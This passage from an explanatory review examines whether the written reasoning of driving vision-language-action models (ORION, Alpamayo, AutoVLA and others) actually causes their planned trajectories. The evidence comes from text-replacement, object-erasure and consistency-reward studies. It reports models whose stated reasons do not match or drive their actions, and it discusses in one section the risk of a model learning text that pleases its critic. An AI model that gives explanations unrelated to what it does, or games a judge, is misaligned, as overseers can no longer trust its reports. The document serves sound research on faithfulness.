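Li, Tian and colleagues (AAAI 2026) ran a similar test in *Drive-R1*. They trained InternVL2, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, to output trajectories without reasoning, and removed the images only at test time. Without them, the model's average distance from the human path improved slightly, from 0.59 to 0.56 metres. The collision rate also fell, from 0.22% to 0.18%, but that difference amounts to less than one of the 799 test samples.

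Because both tests used the same trained model, the result supports the claim that it had learned to plan from text. The detailed prompt included two seconds of past positions, the speed, the acceleration, the steering signal and an instruction such as "left". The test scenes also came from nuScenes, which has many straight roads.

*EgoDyn-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the car's own motion, reports that models answering questions about driving also bypass the images when the prompt contains explicit motion data.

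Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras of driving models and found that not every model ignores its camera input. In a test closer to what matters on the road, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026, *ReactBench-AD*) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, directly on the path the car had driven. They changed nothing else except for adding a shadow, so any change in the plan had to come from the inserted object.

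They measured how much the share of safe plans rose when the model received the edited images instead of the originals. For a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, the gain was 0.96 percentage points for AutoVLA and 0.40 for ReCogDrive, another VLA model. For NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, it was 17.63 points on the same scenes and 35.69 on scenes like those it had trained on, where 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

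So the balance between images and ego inputs differs greatly between models, and DriveMind's result for one kind of model shouldn't be extended to all of them. But the Alpamayo models also showed a gap between text and action, since their reasoning often mentioned the inserted pedestrian but they mostly failed to avoid it.

Theodoridis and colleagues then used edited scenes to retrain only the component of ReCogDrive that produces the trajectory. It learned to brake hard for obstacles, including kinds that were not in the training scenes, so the rest of the model must already have been passing on enough information to detect them. The component's original training had apparently never required that information, because ordinary recordings contain so few emergencies.

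### Whether learning to reason improves the trajectory

Li and colleagues found that training a model on reasoning traces can make its trajectories worse, though they should improve if the traces help it plan. They first trained their model on 3 million driving questions. A version then trained to output only trajectories had an average error of 0.45 metres, compared with 0.56 metres for a version trained on long reasoning. Mixing samples with and without reasoning gave the lowest error before reinforcement learning, 0.41 metres.

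They suggest that a small model struggles to learn complicated reasoning, and that a slightly wrong sentence can lead to a large numerical error. The second suggestion assumes that the text influences the trajectory, though for the worse. Long reasoning could also take up capacity during training even if the finished model doesn't use that reasoning, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

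In *CORAL*, a Princeton senior thesis, Shi (2026) made a better-controlled comparison by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with and without reasoning under identical conditions, then applying the same reinforcement learning to both. The test data came from Waymo and concentrated on rare, dangerous situations, where reasoning should help most. The model with reasoning learned faster, but its final score was 7.96, compared with 7.97 for the model without reasoning.

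NVIDIA's researchers reported the opposite for *Alpamayo-R1*, where training on reasons improved the trajectories. The studies differ in their models, data and measures, so it's hard to say why their results differ. One possible reason is NVIDIA's stricter labelling. Another is that NVIDIA scored the best of six trajectories, which rewards a model for offering a useful variety of plans.

Models that are better at causal reasoning don't seem to plan better either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked models which objects affected the car and what would change if, for instance, the light turned red. It also had them plan a path under such changed conditions. Accuracy on the questions was uncorrelated with accuracy on the paths. Most models either overreacted to the imagined change or kept the plan for the original scene. The study tested only 13 models, so it could have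 missed a moderate correlation.

The equal scores in *CORAL* don't show that the model ignored its reasoning, either. The model could have followed its reasoning in every scene and still earned equal scores, if good reasoning improved some trajectories and bad reasoning worsened about as many others.

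## Editing the reasoning and removing the named object

In 2026, researchers at Uber and at the South Korean university KAIST tested whether driving models' text affects their driving, which comparing text with action can't show. They replaced the text that several released models had written and checked whether the trajectory changed. The KAIST group also erased objects that the models had given as reasons for their actions. The text edits test faithfulness in the strict sense that Foutter and colleagues call mechanistic.

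### How to replace a model's reasoning

The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a scene, writes its reasoning and plans a trajectory.
2. The tester replaces some or all of the reasoning. The model processes the new text token by token, which leaves its internal state as it would be if the model had written that text itself.
3. The model plans again with the same images, ego inputs and random seed.
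4. The tester measures the distance between the two trajectories.

Alpamayo's traces are short enough for a tester to replace a whole one with another sentence. Before planning, ORION generates separate answers about what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do. A tester can replace any of these answers.

The planner still has the images, so an unchanged trajectory shows only that the words had no effect in that scene. They might have changed the trajectory if the images had been less clear.

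The test needs controls because the editing itself could disturb the model. *VLADriveBench*, the Uber study, reinserted each model's original text through the same procedure. Alpamayo's trajectories didn't move, and ORION's moved by less than 2 millimetres, probably because of rounding in the hardware. This rules out a disturbance from the editing. But reinserting the original text would also change nothing if the inserted text never reached the planner, so only an edit that moves the trajectory shows that the text reaches it.

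A model may also react to any unfamiliar wording. Manalu and colleagues, the KAIST group, therefore compared each edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning:

effect of meaning = movement after the edit − movement after the paraphrase

Suppose the original text is "stop because the light is red". If the paraphrase "halt since the signal is red" moves the path by 0.3 metres and "keep going because the light is green" moves it by 0.8 metres, the effect of meaning is the difference, 0.5 metres. If the paraphrase also moved it by 0.8 metres, the effect would be zero.

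### Scores before any editing

*VLADriveBench* tests ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator, using scenes that each have one important feature: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three language models labelled every trace by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 200 samples. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | ORION | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
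|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pedestrian in the lane, 10–20 m away | 25% | 75% | 76% |
| Mentions a red light, 10–20 m away | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| Gives the right colour if it mentions a red light, under 10 m | 54% | 72% | 87% |
| Invents something, with a pedestrian in the lane 10–20 m away | 60% | 20% | 18% |
| Text matches action, crossing pedestrian under 10 m away | 92% | 40% | 47% |
| Text matches action, stopped car in the lane 10–20 m away | 92% | 64% | 13% |

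ORION's text is the least reliable about the scene. Its three answers contradicted one another in 14.3% of 126 hand-checked traces, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. Some of Alpamayo's omissions are sensible. Version 1.5 mentioned a stopped car in the next lane 99% of the time from more than 20 metres away, but only 72% at 10 to 20 metres, when the car no longer mattered.

The researchers labeled both the text and the action as accelerating, keeping speed or slowing down, and allowed more than one label in unclear cases. They counted a match when the text and action shared a label. ORION scored between 74% and 100% in every type of scene. Alpamayo often scored much lower close to an obstacle, because it braked early and was already moving slowly while its text still called for slowing down.

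The scoring may also put Alpamayo at a disadvantage. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, nearly all its actions had "keep speed" as their main label, regardless of the text. A speed change had to exceed 10% to count clearly as acceleration. If that threshold applies to a single control step of a tenth of a second, a car at 3 metres per second would have to accelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared, which is faster than most drivers accelerate when pulling away. ORION's target speed comes from a different control program, so the two models' scores aren't strictly comparable.

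Even so, someone who had only these scores would conclude that ORION is the model that acts on its text.

### ORION speeds up for a pedestrian in the text

The researchers then had ORION drive along an empty street with a green light and replaced its answers at every step. The table shows the average change, over nine random seeds, in the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds.

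| Inserted text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
| The light is red, so slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
| Text that ORION once wrote while braking | −0.43 m |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "depicts", 3 times | +0.23 m |
| "depicts", 150 times | −3.72 m |

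When given a sentence about a pedestrian while the cameras showed an empty road, ORION planned to travel further, though a sensible planner might have ignored the sentence. When it drove on these plans, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second, and the number of steps in which it braked fell from 20 per run to about one.

The text ORION had written while braking did slow it down, although that text describes a clear road and recommends keeping speed. Shuffling the words made no real difference. Every description ORION wrote on this route contained the word "depicts", so the researchers tried inserting only that word, and it had nearly twice the effect of the coherent text. Repeating the word more times generally slowed ORION more.

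ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but very little of the effect comes from the text's meaning. On a second route, shuffling weakened the effect from −0.31 to −0.24 metres, so word order may matter a little. ORION's text and actions must match so well mostly because both depend on the same images.

### Alpamayo 1.5 brakes for a car in the text

On the same empty street, the researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 the sentence "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane." The distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.39 metres on average. A similar sentence about a pedestrian reduced it by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road increased it by 0.08 metres. Each change went in the direction its sentence called for, so the changes can't be a general reaction to inserted sentences.

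*VLADriveBench* also reports these effects as Cohen's d:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

The value of d was −1.04 for the car, −0.98 for the pedestrian and +0.60 for accelerating. By convention, anything beyond ±0.8 is a large effect, but d measures a change relative to its spread, so it shows how consistent the change is, not how far the car moves. Constant braking at about 0.2 metres per second squared would shorten a two-second plan by 0.39 metres, which a passenger would barely notice, even though the sentence called for a stop.

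The effect grew when the car drove on these plans and received the same sentence at every step. With the car sentence, it was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after two seconds, 10.2 metres after four and 20.1 metres after 5.9, which is about a third of the route. With the pedestrian sentence, it fell 14.9 metres behind. Some of this growth probably comes from the ego inputs, because once the car has slowed, its recent motion suggests further slowing. But the text must have started the slowing, since nothing else differed between the runs.

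On a suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced this text with the sentence about accelerating, the model finished the route every time. The false reasons seem to have kept it from finishing.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera images, so CARLA's images are unfamiliar to it and may influence it less than real ones would. The researchers therefore treat the size of the effects as an upper bound. They expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads because Alpamayo's architecture gives the planner access to the text. Alpamayo 1 has the same architecture, but the car sentence shortened its plans by only 0.07 metres, which weakens that argument.

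### "Road is clear" in front of a real obstacle

The researchers also put an actual obstacle on the simulated road and kept inserting the sentence about a clear road. Without the inserted text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane, the text had no effect.

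The researchers conclude that text can override what the cameras show only if the obstacle isn't visually prominent. Four trials per condition are too few to distinguish the two pedestrian positions, but the contrast with the stopped car is clear. Size may not fully explain this contrast, because the model could also have learned a stronger braking response to cars than to people.

This result makes Alpamayo 1.5's text a better explanation than ORION's but also a greater risk, because mistakes in the text can affect how the car drives. The inserted sentence was an extreme case, but the model's own text omitted a pedestrian in the lane 14% to 24% of the time, depending on the distance.

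### Five edits to four models

Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real driving: 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They tested AutoVLA on both, ORION on the first, and Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 on the second, usually with three random seeds. Each model wrote its own reasoning, which they then edited in five ways:

- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
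- **Swap** inserts a decision sentence from another scene, such as one about accelerating behind a lead vehicle in place of one about slowing for speed bumps.
- **Negate** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, for instance by stating that there is no need to stop.
- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision, for instance from passing a truck on the right to passing it on the left.

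A second language model checked that the negated and mistaken versions changed the decision. The table gives the average movement of the trajectory (ADE), minus the movement caused by a paraphrase, as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking all the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Movement with blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
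| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. Rewriting the decision moved ORION's path no further than a paraphrase did, which fits the Uber results. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so the pattern doesn't depend on one set of scenes.

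The comparison between models isn't quite even, though. In Alpamayo, the swapped, negated and mistaken versions replaced the whole trace. In AutoVLA they replaced only the part that explains the action, and in ORION only the justification after the recommended action, so the remaining text could still point to the original decision. Song and colleagues' replacement test on DriveMind had the same limitation. This matters less for ORION, because the Uber team replaced all three answers and still found that their meaning had almost no effect.

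Of the four models, only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Manalu and colleagues still call the link between reasoning and action weak, because even the strongest edit had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

That depends on how far the plan would move if the model fully obeyed its text. Suppose the edit changes "nudge right" to "nudge left", and the path moves from one metre right of its line to one metre left. If the two plans separate steadily until they end 2 metres apart, the ADE is about 1 metre, or 30% of the effect of blank cameras. An edit from "keep speed" to "stop" could produce a much larger distance. A score of 19% could therefore mean that the model obeys its text fairly closely in some scenes and not at all in others, and the average doesn't separate them.

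Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can follow a wrong sentence but seems to plan much the same path without one. Its usual text probably repeats a decision the planner would reach anyway from the images and recent motion.

### Erasing the named object

Manalu and colleagues also removed the object that the reasoning named from the camera images and let the model write and plan afresh.

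The researchers first took the object's name from the model's own reasoning, such as "the stopped truck". An object detector located the object, another program outlined and tracked it through the video from every camera that showed it, and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model called ObjectClear then replaced the object with background. Five annotators had rated ObjectClear 4.61 out of 5 for realism and clean removal, against 3.65 and 3.40 for two alternatives, largely because it also removes shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded scenes with leftover clues, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA. ORION isn't included because few DriveLM scenes had a single removable object that its reasoning would name.

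In their new reasoning, the models never treated the erased object as still there. This is good evidence that their text depends on the images, unlike GPT-4o's driving answers, which were just as good without images.

The trajectories were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. After the truck was removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory was almost the same. So the truck wasn't necessary for the first path, and the second path didn't follow the new text. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs and don't report how often they occur.

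An unchanged path doesn't prove that the truck had no influence. The ego inputs still come from the original drive, so if the car had already begun to move right because of the truck, they would still include that motion after the truck was erased. The second vehicle alone might also have caused the same path. A stricter test would run a simulated drive without the object from the start, so that the car's motion could change too.

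*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo 1. The model's trajectories moved 5.3 times as far when its reasoning changed as when it stayed the same. This doesn't show that the reasoning changed the path, because a stronger disturbance could alter both without either affecting the other.

### Left, right and bends in the road

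Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. For every scene in which the text specified a move to the left or right, they recorded on which side of the car's starting line the trajectory ended. They call the share of scenes in which the two directions matched "directional follow-through".

| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
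| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Taken literally, Alpamayo's stated direction is no better than a coin toss. But the measure takes no account of the shape of the road. Over a distance s, a bend of radius R moves a car sideways by about

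s² / (2R)

At 10 metres per second, Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan covers 64 metres. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the lane moves the endpoint 4.1 metres sideways. A car that nudges one metre left on a right-hand bend would end about 3 metres right of its initial line of travel, and the measure would count this as a contradiction.

Yu and colleagues found a case of this kind in Alpamayo 1.5. The text says to nudge left because a trash bin sticks out into the lane, and the car does move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The trajectory still ends 6.58 metres to the right because the lane bends right.

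Researchers collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Human judges rated 100 of the texts as true to the scene, safe and coherent, and found that the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of those. Language models judging from raw coordinates wrongly flagged many pairs as mismatched. Adding information about the lane corrected 21 of these errors. In 16 of the 21, the car's sideways movement relative to the lane differed by at least a metre from its sideways movement relative to its initial heading.

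The 74% can't directly replace the 46%, because it also covers stopping, following and keeping the lane, and it leaves out unreliable texts. One person also made most of the judgements. But if left and right bends are about equally common and unrelated to the stated direction, large bends would push the endpoint measure towards 50% even for a model that always nudged in the direction it stated. They could also hide a real gap of a metre or two between the "left" and "right" groups. Rerunning the KAIST test with distances from the lane centre would show how much of the mismatch is real.

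AutoVLA's high score has a different weakness, because the model receives a driving instruction that can determine both the stated turn and the path. The typical gap of 7 metres suggests turns at junctions more than small nudges. Swapping or negating the stated decision moved the path at most 4% as far as blanking the cameras did. Like ORION's, AutoVLA's path mostly agrees with its text but doesn't depend on what the text means.

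### Conflicting results on Alpamayo 1.5

*VLADriveBench* describes Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues describe the link as weak, but their measurements differ less than those descriptions suggest. If the mild braking in the Uber test continued for 6.4 seconds, it would shorten the plan by about 4 metres. The KAIST edits that changed the meaning moved the endpoint by 1.6 to 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. The simulator result is about twice as large, as one would expect if CARLA's unfamiliar images make the model rely more on the text. The Uber team also used empty roads, with no visible object to counteract the text's influence, whereas the KAIST recordings often showed the object that had led to the original decision.

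The two studies also tested different movements. All the Uber interventions concerned speed. The KAIST edits covered both speed and steering, but the follow-through figures cover only steering. Alpamayo 1.5 may follow its text more closely when the text says "stop" than when it says "nudge left", but the endpoint measure is too rough to show this.

In at least one example, the reasoning text affected the steering. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, had Alpamayo 1.5's action expert compute each step with and without the reasoning text and blended the two results. In one reconstructed scene, the text called for a lane change where none was possible, and the planned path left the recorded route. The path turned more sharply when they gave the text more weight.

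They also removed the text completely and kept everything else the same. On 358 scenes, the error of the planned paths fell by 3.3%. When the model drove through 300 scenes, it passed 243 without the text and 252 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce with one run per scene. As in the KAIST deletion test, Alpamayo 1.5 drove about as well without its reasoning. Similar scores could still hide changes in individual paths, though, as in *CORAL*.

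Chembu and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with the others. They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in a single real scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light, with five texts that included an emergency stop for a red light and turns in both directions. They saw no difference between the trajectories, even when they hid the images and ego inputs from the planner, which should have left the text as its main source of information.

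Chembu and colleagues judged the result from plotted paths, where a change of 0.4 metres, like the one in the Uber test, would be hard to see. But the complete lack of response without images or ego inputs is suspicious. They describe no check that the inserted text reached Alpamayo's planner. Both larger studies found that inserted text can reach it, and one scene is too little evidence to outweigh them.

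### Reinforcement learning and the newer version

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to its text more strongly than Alpamayo 1 in both studies. In the Uber test, the braking sentences shortened its plans by six to eight times as much as Alpamayo 1's, although the paper's summary gives the overall difference as three to five times. This gap doesn't show in Cohen's d, which with the car sentence is −1.08 for Alpamayo 1 and about the same for version 1.5, because the researchers calculated it from averages for each random seed, which vary much less than single plans.

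*VLADriveBench* credits the improvement to reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues write that the two versions differ only in this later training. But the Uber paper itself states that version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model, which Chembu and colleagues identify as Cosmos-Reason-2, and more training data. Any of these changes could have made the planner more responsive to text. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, someone would have to run the same edits on one model just before and just after that stage.

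## Designs that tie the explanation to the action

Attention alignment and Alpamayo's agreement reward make a driving model's text match its controller or its path more closely, but neither makes the stated reason affect the path. Researchers have since tried to tie the reason to the path more strongly by rewarding models for reasoning that is consistent at every step, copying the reasoning from the planner that produced the training path, letting stated facts rule out paths, and making a planner score its paths using only named concepts.

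### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it names the right cause.

The researchers first examined whether better text goes with better driving. An annotator compared the reasoning of two Alpamayo versions, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes and judged whether each text fitted the image. The researchers then recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The later version reduced sideways error most reliably where its text was also better. But it also reduced the error where both texts were equally wrong, and even where the earlier version's text was better. The researchers call the link inconclusive, which is fair because the 200 scenes were split into six categories.

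Their own model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then the path. At a red light, it might describe the light, explain that the car must wait for it, choose "stop for static constraints" with "lane keeping", and plan a path that slows. Under their strictest definition of faithfulness, each step depends only on the one before:

p(text, path | inputs) = p(description | inputs) × p(justification | description) × p(decision | justification) × p(path | decision)

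No useful controller could satisfy this with the fixed list of decisions. The list has 8 options for speed and 12 for steering, which allow at most 96 combinations. A stop line 15 metres away and one 40 metres away lead to the same decision, so a planner given only the decision couldn't determine where to stop. The real model can use the images and all the text written so far to generate its path.

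Foutter and colleagues therefore train for a weaker property, consistency between five pairs:

1. the image and the description;
2. the description and the justification;
3. the justification and the decision;
4. the decision and the path;
5. the justification and the path.

A critic called Pinocchio, a language model with 4 billion parameters, estimates the probability that each pair is consistent. It learned from 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, including ordinary outputs and outputs with contradictions the researchers had inserted. On 250 held-out examples, its balanced accuracy was 87% overall, but 81% for the first pair and 78% for the second.

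The model then trains with GRPO, the method used for *Alpamayo-R1*, on a combined reward:

reward = −ADE + ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃ + ln c₄ + ln c₅ + format reward

where ADE is measured against the human path and c₁ to c₅ are the critic's probabilities. Suppose all five are 0.9, and the logarithms add up to −0.53. If the path speeds up although the text calls for braking, c₄ and c₅ might drop to 0.1, and the sum falls to −4.92. With the terms simply added, this contradiction costs as much as 4.4 metres of extra path error. As with the agreement reward in *Alpamayo-R1*, a model can avoid the cost by changing either its path or its text.

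The researchers compared this reward with others on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, using Gemini to judge consistency. All the models had been trained on American roads.

| Reward after the initial training | ADE | All five pairs consistent | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
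| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Path accuracy, with swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The paper's reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between a score of 61.4 and scores of 57.5 and 43.4. On about 15,000 American scenes, the smaller gain shrank to 2.4 points. Pinocchio outscores the reference reward because its text matches the path better. Its descriptions fit the image less often, probably because the critic is weak at judging them. Its path error was about 4% higher than with a reward for accuracy alone.

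The reward with swapped reasoning comes closest to rewarding a causal link between reasoning and action, because it tests the model's reasoning against alternatives from earlier outputs. Yet the model trained with it was no more consistent than the one trained for path accuracy. The reward may not have strengthened the link, or the consistency checks may be unable to detect that it did. Editing the reasoning text in both trained models and checking whether their paths change would show which.

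### The risk of pleasing the judge

Gemini, given the path the car had driven, also wrote the reasoning from which the model first learned, so it supplied the original examples, the critic's labels and the final scores. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of vague justification, the model can learn to write it, Pinocchio will reward it and the final score will rise.

To check Gemini's judgements, four people labelled 100 of the critic's training examples. Gemini's judgements matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. For most pairs, the people agreed with one another about as often. This makes gross errors unlikely. But the examples predate the reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't cover text that a model has learned to write because the critic rewards it. To cover that text, people would also have to label the finished model's outputs.

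A better critic would remove only part of the problem, because a model can still pass all five checks without using its text.

Foutter and colleagues also tested the models on unusual hazards. They used Gemini to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes and to judge whether each model's text and path responded to the hazard. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but sped up, and Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The Pinocchio model braked and gave the cyclist as its reason.

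The Pinocchio model gave a suitable response, correctly linked to its reasoning, in 7.6% of all scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported improvement of 1.6 times amounts to five scenes against three, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The separate scores for text and path are more revealing. The Pinocchio model's text responded suitably in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two were unrelated, both would respond in about

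12 × 21 / 66 = 3.8 scenes

The observed figure of five is hardly higher. It counts only scenes where the reason was also correctly linked to the action, so the text and the path may have responded together more often than that. Still, in at least 9 of the 21 scenes where the path responded suitably, the text didn't, so the path's response in those scenes didn't come from a reason the model had written down.

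### Reasoning copied from a rule-based planner

Human annotators and language models can only guess why a driver braked. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid guessing by replacing the driver with software whose reasons they can record.

They use three rule-based planners in simulation. The simplest is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which in its standard form computes

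acceleration = A × (1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (g* / g)²)

where A is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed and v₀ its desired speed, g is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and g* is the gap the planner wants at the current speeds. Suppose A is 1 metre per second squared, the car drives at 10 metres per second and wants to reach 15, and the gap is 25 metres but should be 30. The acceleration is then 1 − 0.20 − 1.44 = −0.64, so the car brakes. Without the vehicle ahead, the last term disappears and the car accelerates at 0.80. "The car slows down because the gap is too short" is therefore an exact account of the planner's decision.

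The second planner adds rules for changing lanes. The third generates several candidate paths, rejects unsafe ones and scores the rest. A program records each planner's internal state without altering the planner's computation, then turns that record into a four-part text covering the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. Gao and colleagues normally use whichever planner drives best in each type of scene.

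They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model, to generate both this text and the planner's path from camera images, the car's recent motion and the route. The data came from 520 simulated scenarios. The table shows the model's error over three seconds, measured against the planner's path, and its miss rate, the share of paths whose error exceeded a set threshold.

| Text before the path | ADE, 3 cameras | Miss rate, 3 cameras | ADE, 8 cameras | Miss rate, 8 cameras |
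|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

The 45% error reduction with three cameras is much larger than the 13% in *Alpamayo-R1*, though the comparison is loose. These texts describe the rules that generated the correct answer, while a human driver's path follows no such rules. The model without text also did worse with eight cameras than with three, which suggests it hadn't learned to use the extra images well. Part of the gain may come from text making training easier.

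Gao and colleagues write that the reasoning is coupled to the motion "by construction". This is true of the planner, which has to use the gap to compute its braking, but it isn't guaranteed for the network, which only has to produce the same text and path and can learn each of them from the images. If brake lights in the training scenes usually come on when the gap gets short, the network can brake for the lights and still write about the gap. Its text would then be a faithful explanation of the planner but not of the network, which is what drives the car.

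These labels avoid the problem of a stranger inventing the reason. They also allow an unusually precise editing test. If a tester changes the stated gap in the IDM example from 25 to 50 metres, the formula gives an acceleration of +0.44 instead of −0.64. A network that had learned to use its text the way the planner uses the gap should change its path by a corresponding amount. With human-written reasons, a tester can predict at most the direction of the change. The published driving scores come from unedited text, so they can't show whether the network would pass this test.

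The method also needs a planner to run, so it can't produce reasons for recordings of human drivers. The model learns the planners' mistakes. When the lane-changing planner was the only teacher, the three-second error rose to 3.60 metres, because its rules don't cover many turns and junctions.

### Facts that rule out paths

Jain and colleagues leave the planner unchanged and let the text intervene from outside. Their planner, Drive-JEPA, proposes 32 paths and gives each a score. A separate vision-language model fills in a fact sheet about the scene, and a program removes every path that breaks one of five rules. A path fails if it

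- leaves the stated free width by more than half a metre;
- comes within half a metre of a stated road user;
- enters an oncoming lane;
- crosses the stop line at a red light;
- goes more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance.

The car takes the highest-scoring path that remains. If none remains, it takes the planner's original choice.

Suppose the fact sheet lists a red light with a stop line 20 metres ahead. The planner's three best paths take the front of the car 32, 24 and 18 metres forward, in that order of preference. The check removes the first two, so the car takes the third and stops before the line. Anyone can delete the red light from the fact sheet, run the program again and confirm that the car would have taken the first path. "The car stops because the light is red" therefore faithfully explains why the car took the third path instead of the first, without any assumption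 about what happens inside a neural network.

The explanation may still be false. On navhard, a difficult benchmark of 5,912 real and simulated frames, the check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of them. The other changes resemble the phantom vehicle in Kenny and colleagues' road tests, where the explanation accurately described the planner but not the road. The language model also missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and the check can't react to a light that isn't on the sheet.

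The driving improved slightly. Scores on navhard run from 0 to 100 and cover collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

| Facts used by the check | Score | Gain over no check | Gain over a control without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | – | – |
| From the language model | 43.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact, from maps and annotations | 45.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The control switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. It was needed because changing a poor planner's first choice can help whatever the reason for the change. With the language model's facts, the 95% interval for the gain over the control (given in brackets) includes zero, so the content of the facts may have contributed nothing. When the facts were exact, their content clearly helped. But when Jain and colleagues trained the language model further and improved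 several kinds of facts, the gain over no check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Facts that are more accurate on average can still be wrong in the few frames where they decide the path.

One of the two trained components that showed no benefit from the facts chose between the 32 paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the frames, so it did use them, but its chosen path was consistent with the fact sheet only about half the time. An intervention test alone would have shown that the facts influenced this component, but not whether it used them sensibly.

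Jain and colleagues then improved the planner with two components that use no stated facts, which raised its score to 51.8. This stronger system kept only the free-distance rule, as a limit on how far the car could go. The rule added 0.3 points on navhard, within the margin of error, and lowered the score by 2.0 points on navtest, a larger set of mostly easier scenes. It raised the score by 3.7 points in 344 difficult navtest scenes but lowered it by 2.1 points in the rest, often by stopping the car short. Even in the difficult scenes, facts taken from other scenes worked about as well as the right ones, so the gain probably came from stopping earlier.

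This design also explains only the changes it makes to the planner's first choice. When that choice breaks no rule, the fact sheet gives no reason for it. For example, if Drive-JEPA slows for brake lights on its own and the check doesn't change its path, a passenger gets a list of true facts but no explanation of the slowing.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes every decision depend on named quantities. One part of the network turns its input x into a short list of concept readings c, such as "close to cyclist", and another computes the action from these readings alone:

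c = g(x), action = f(c)

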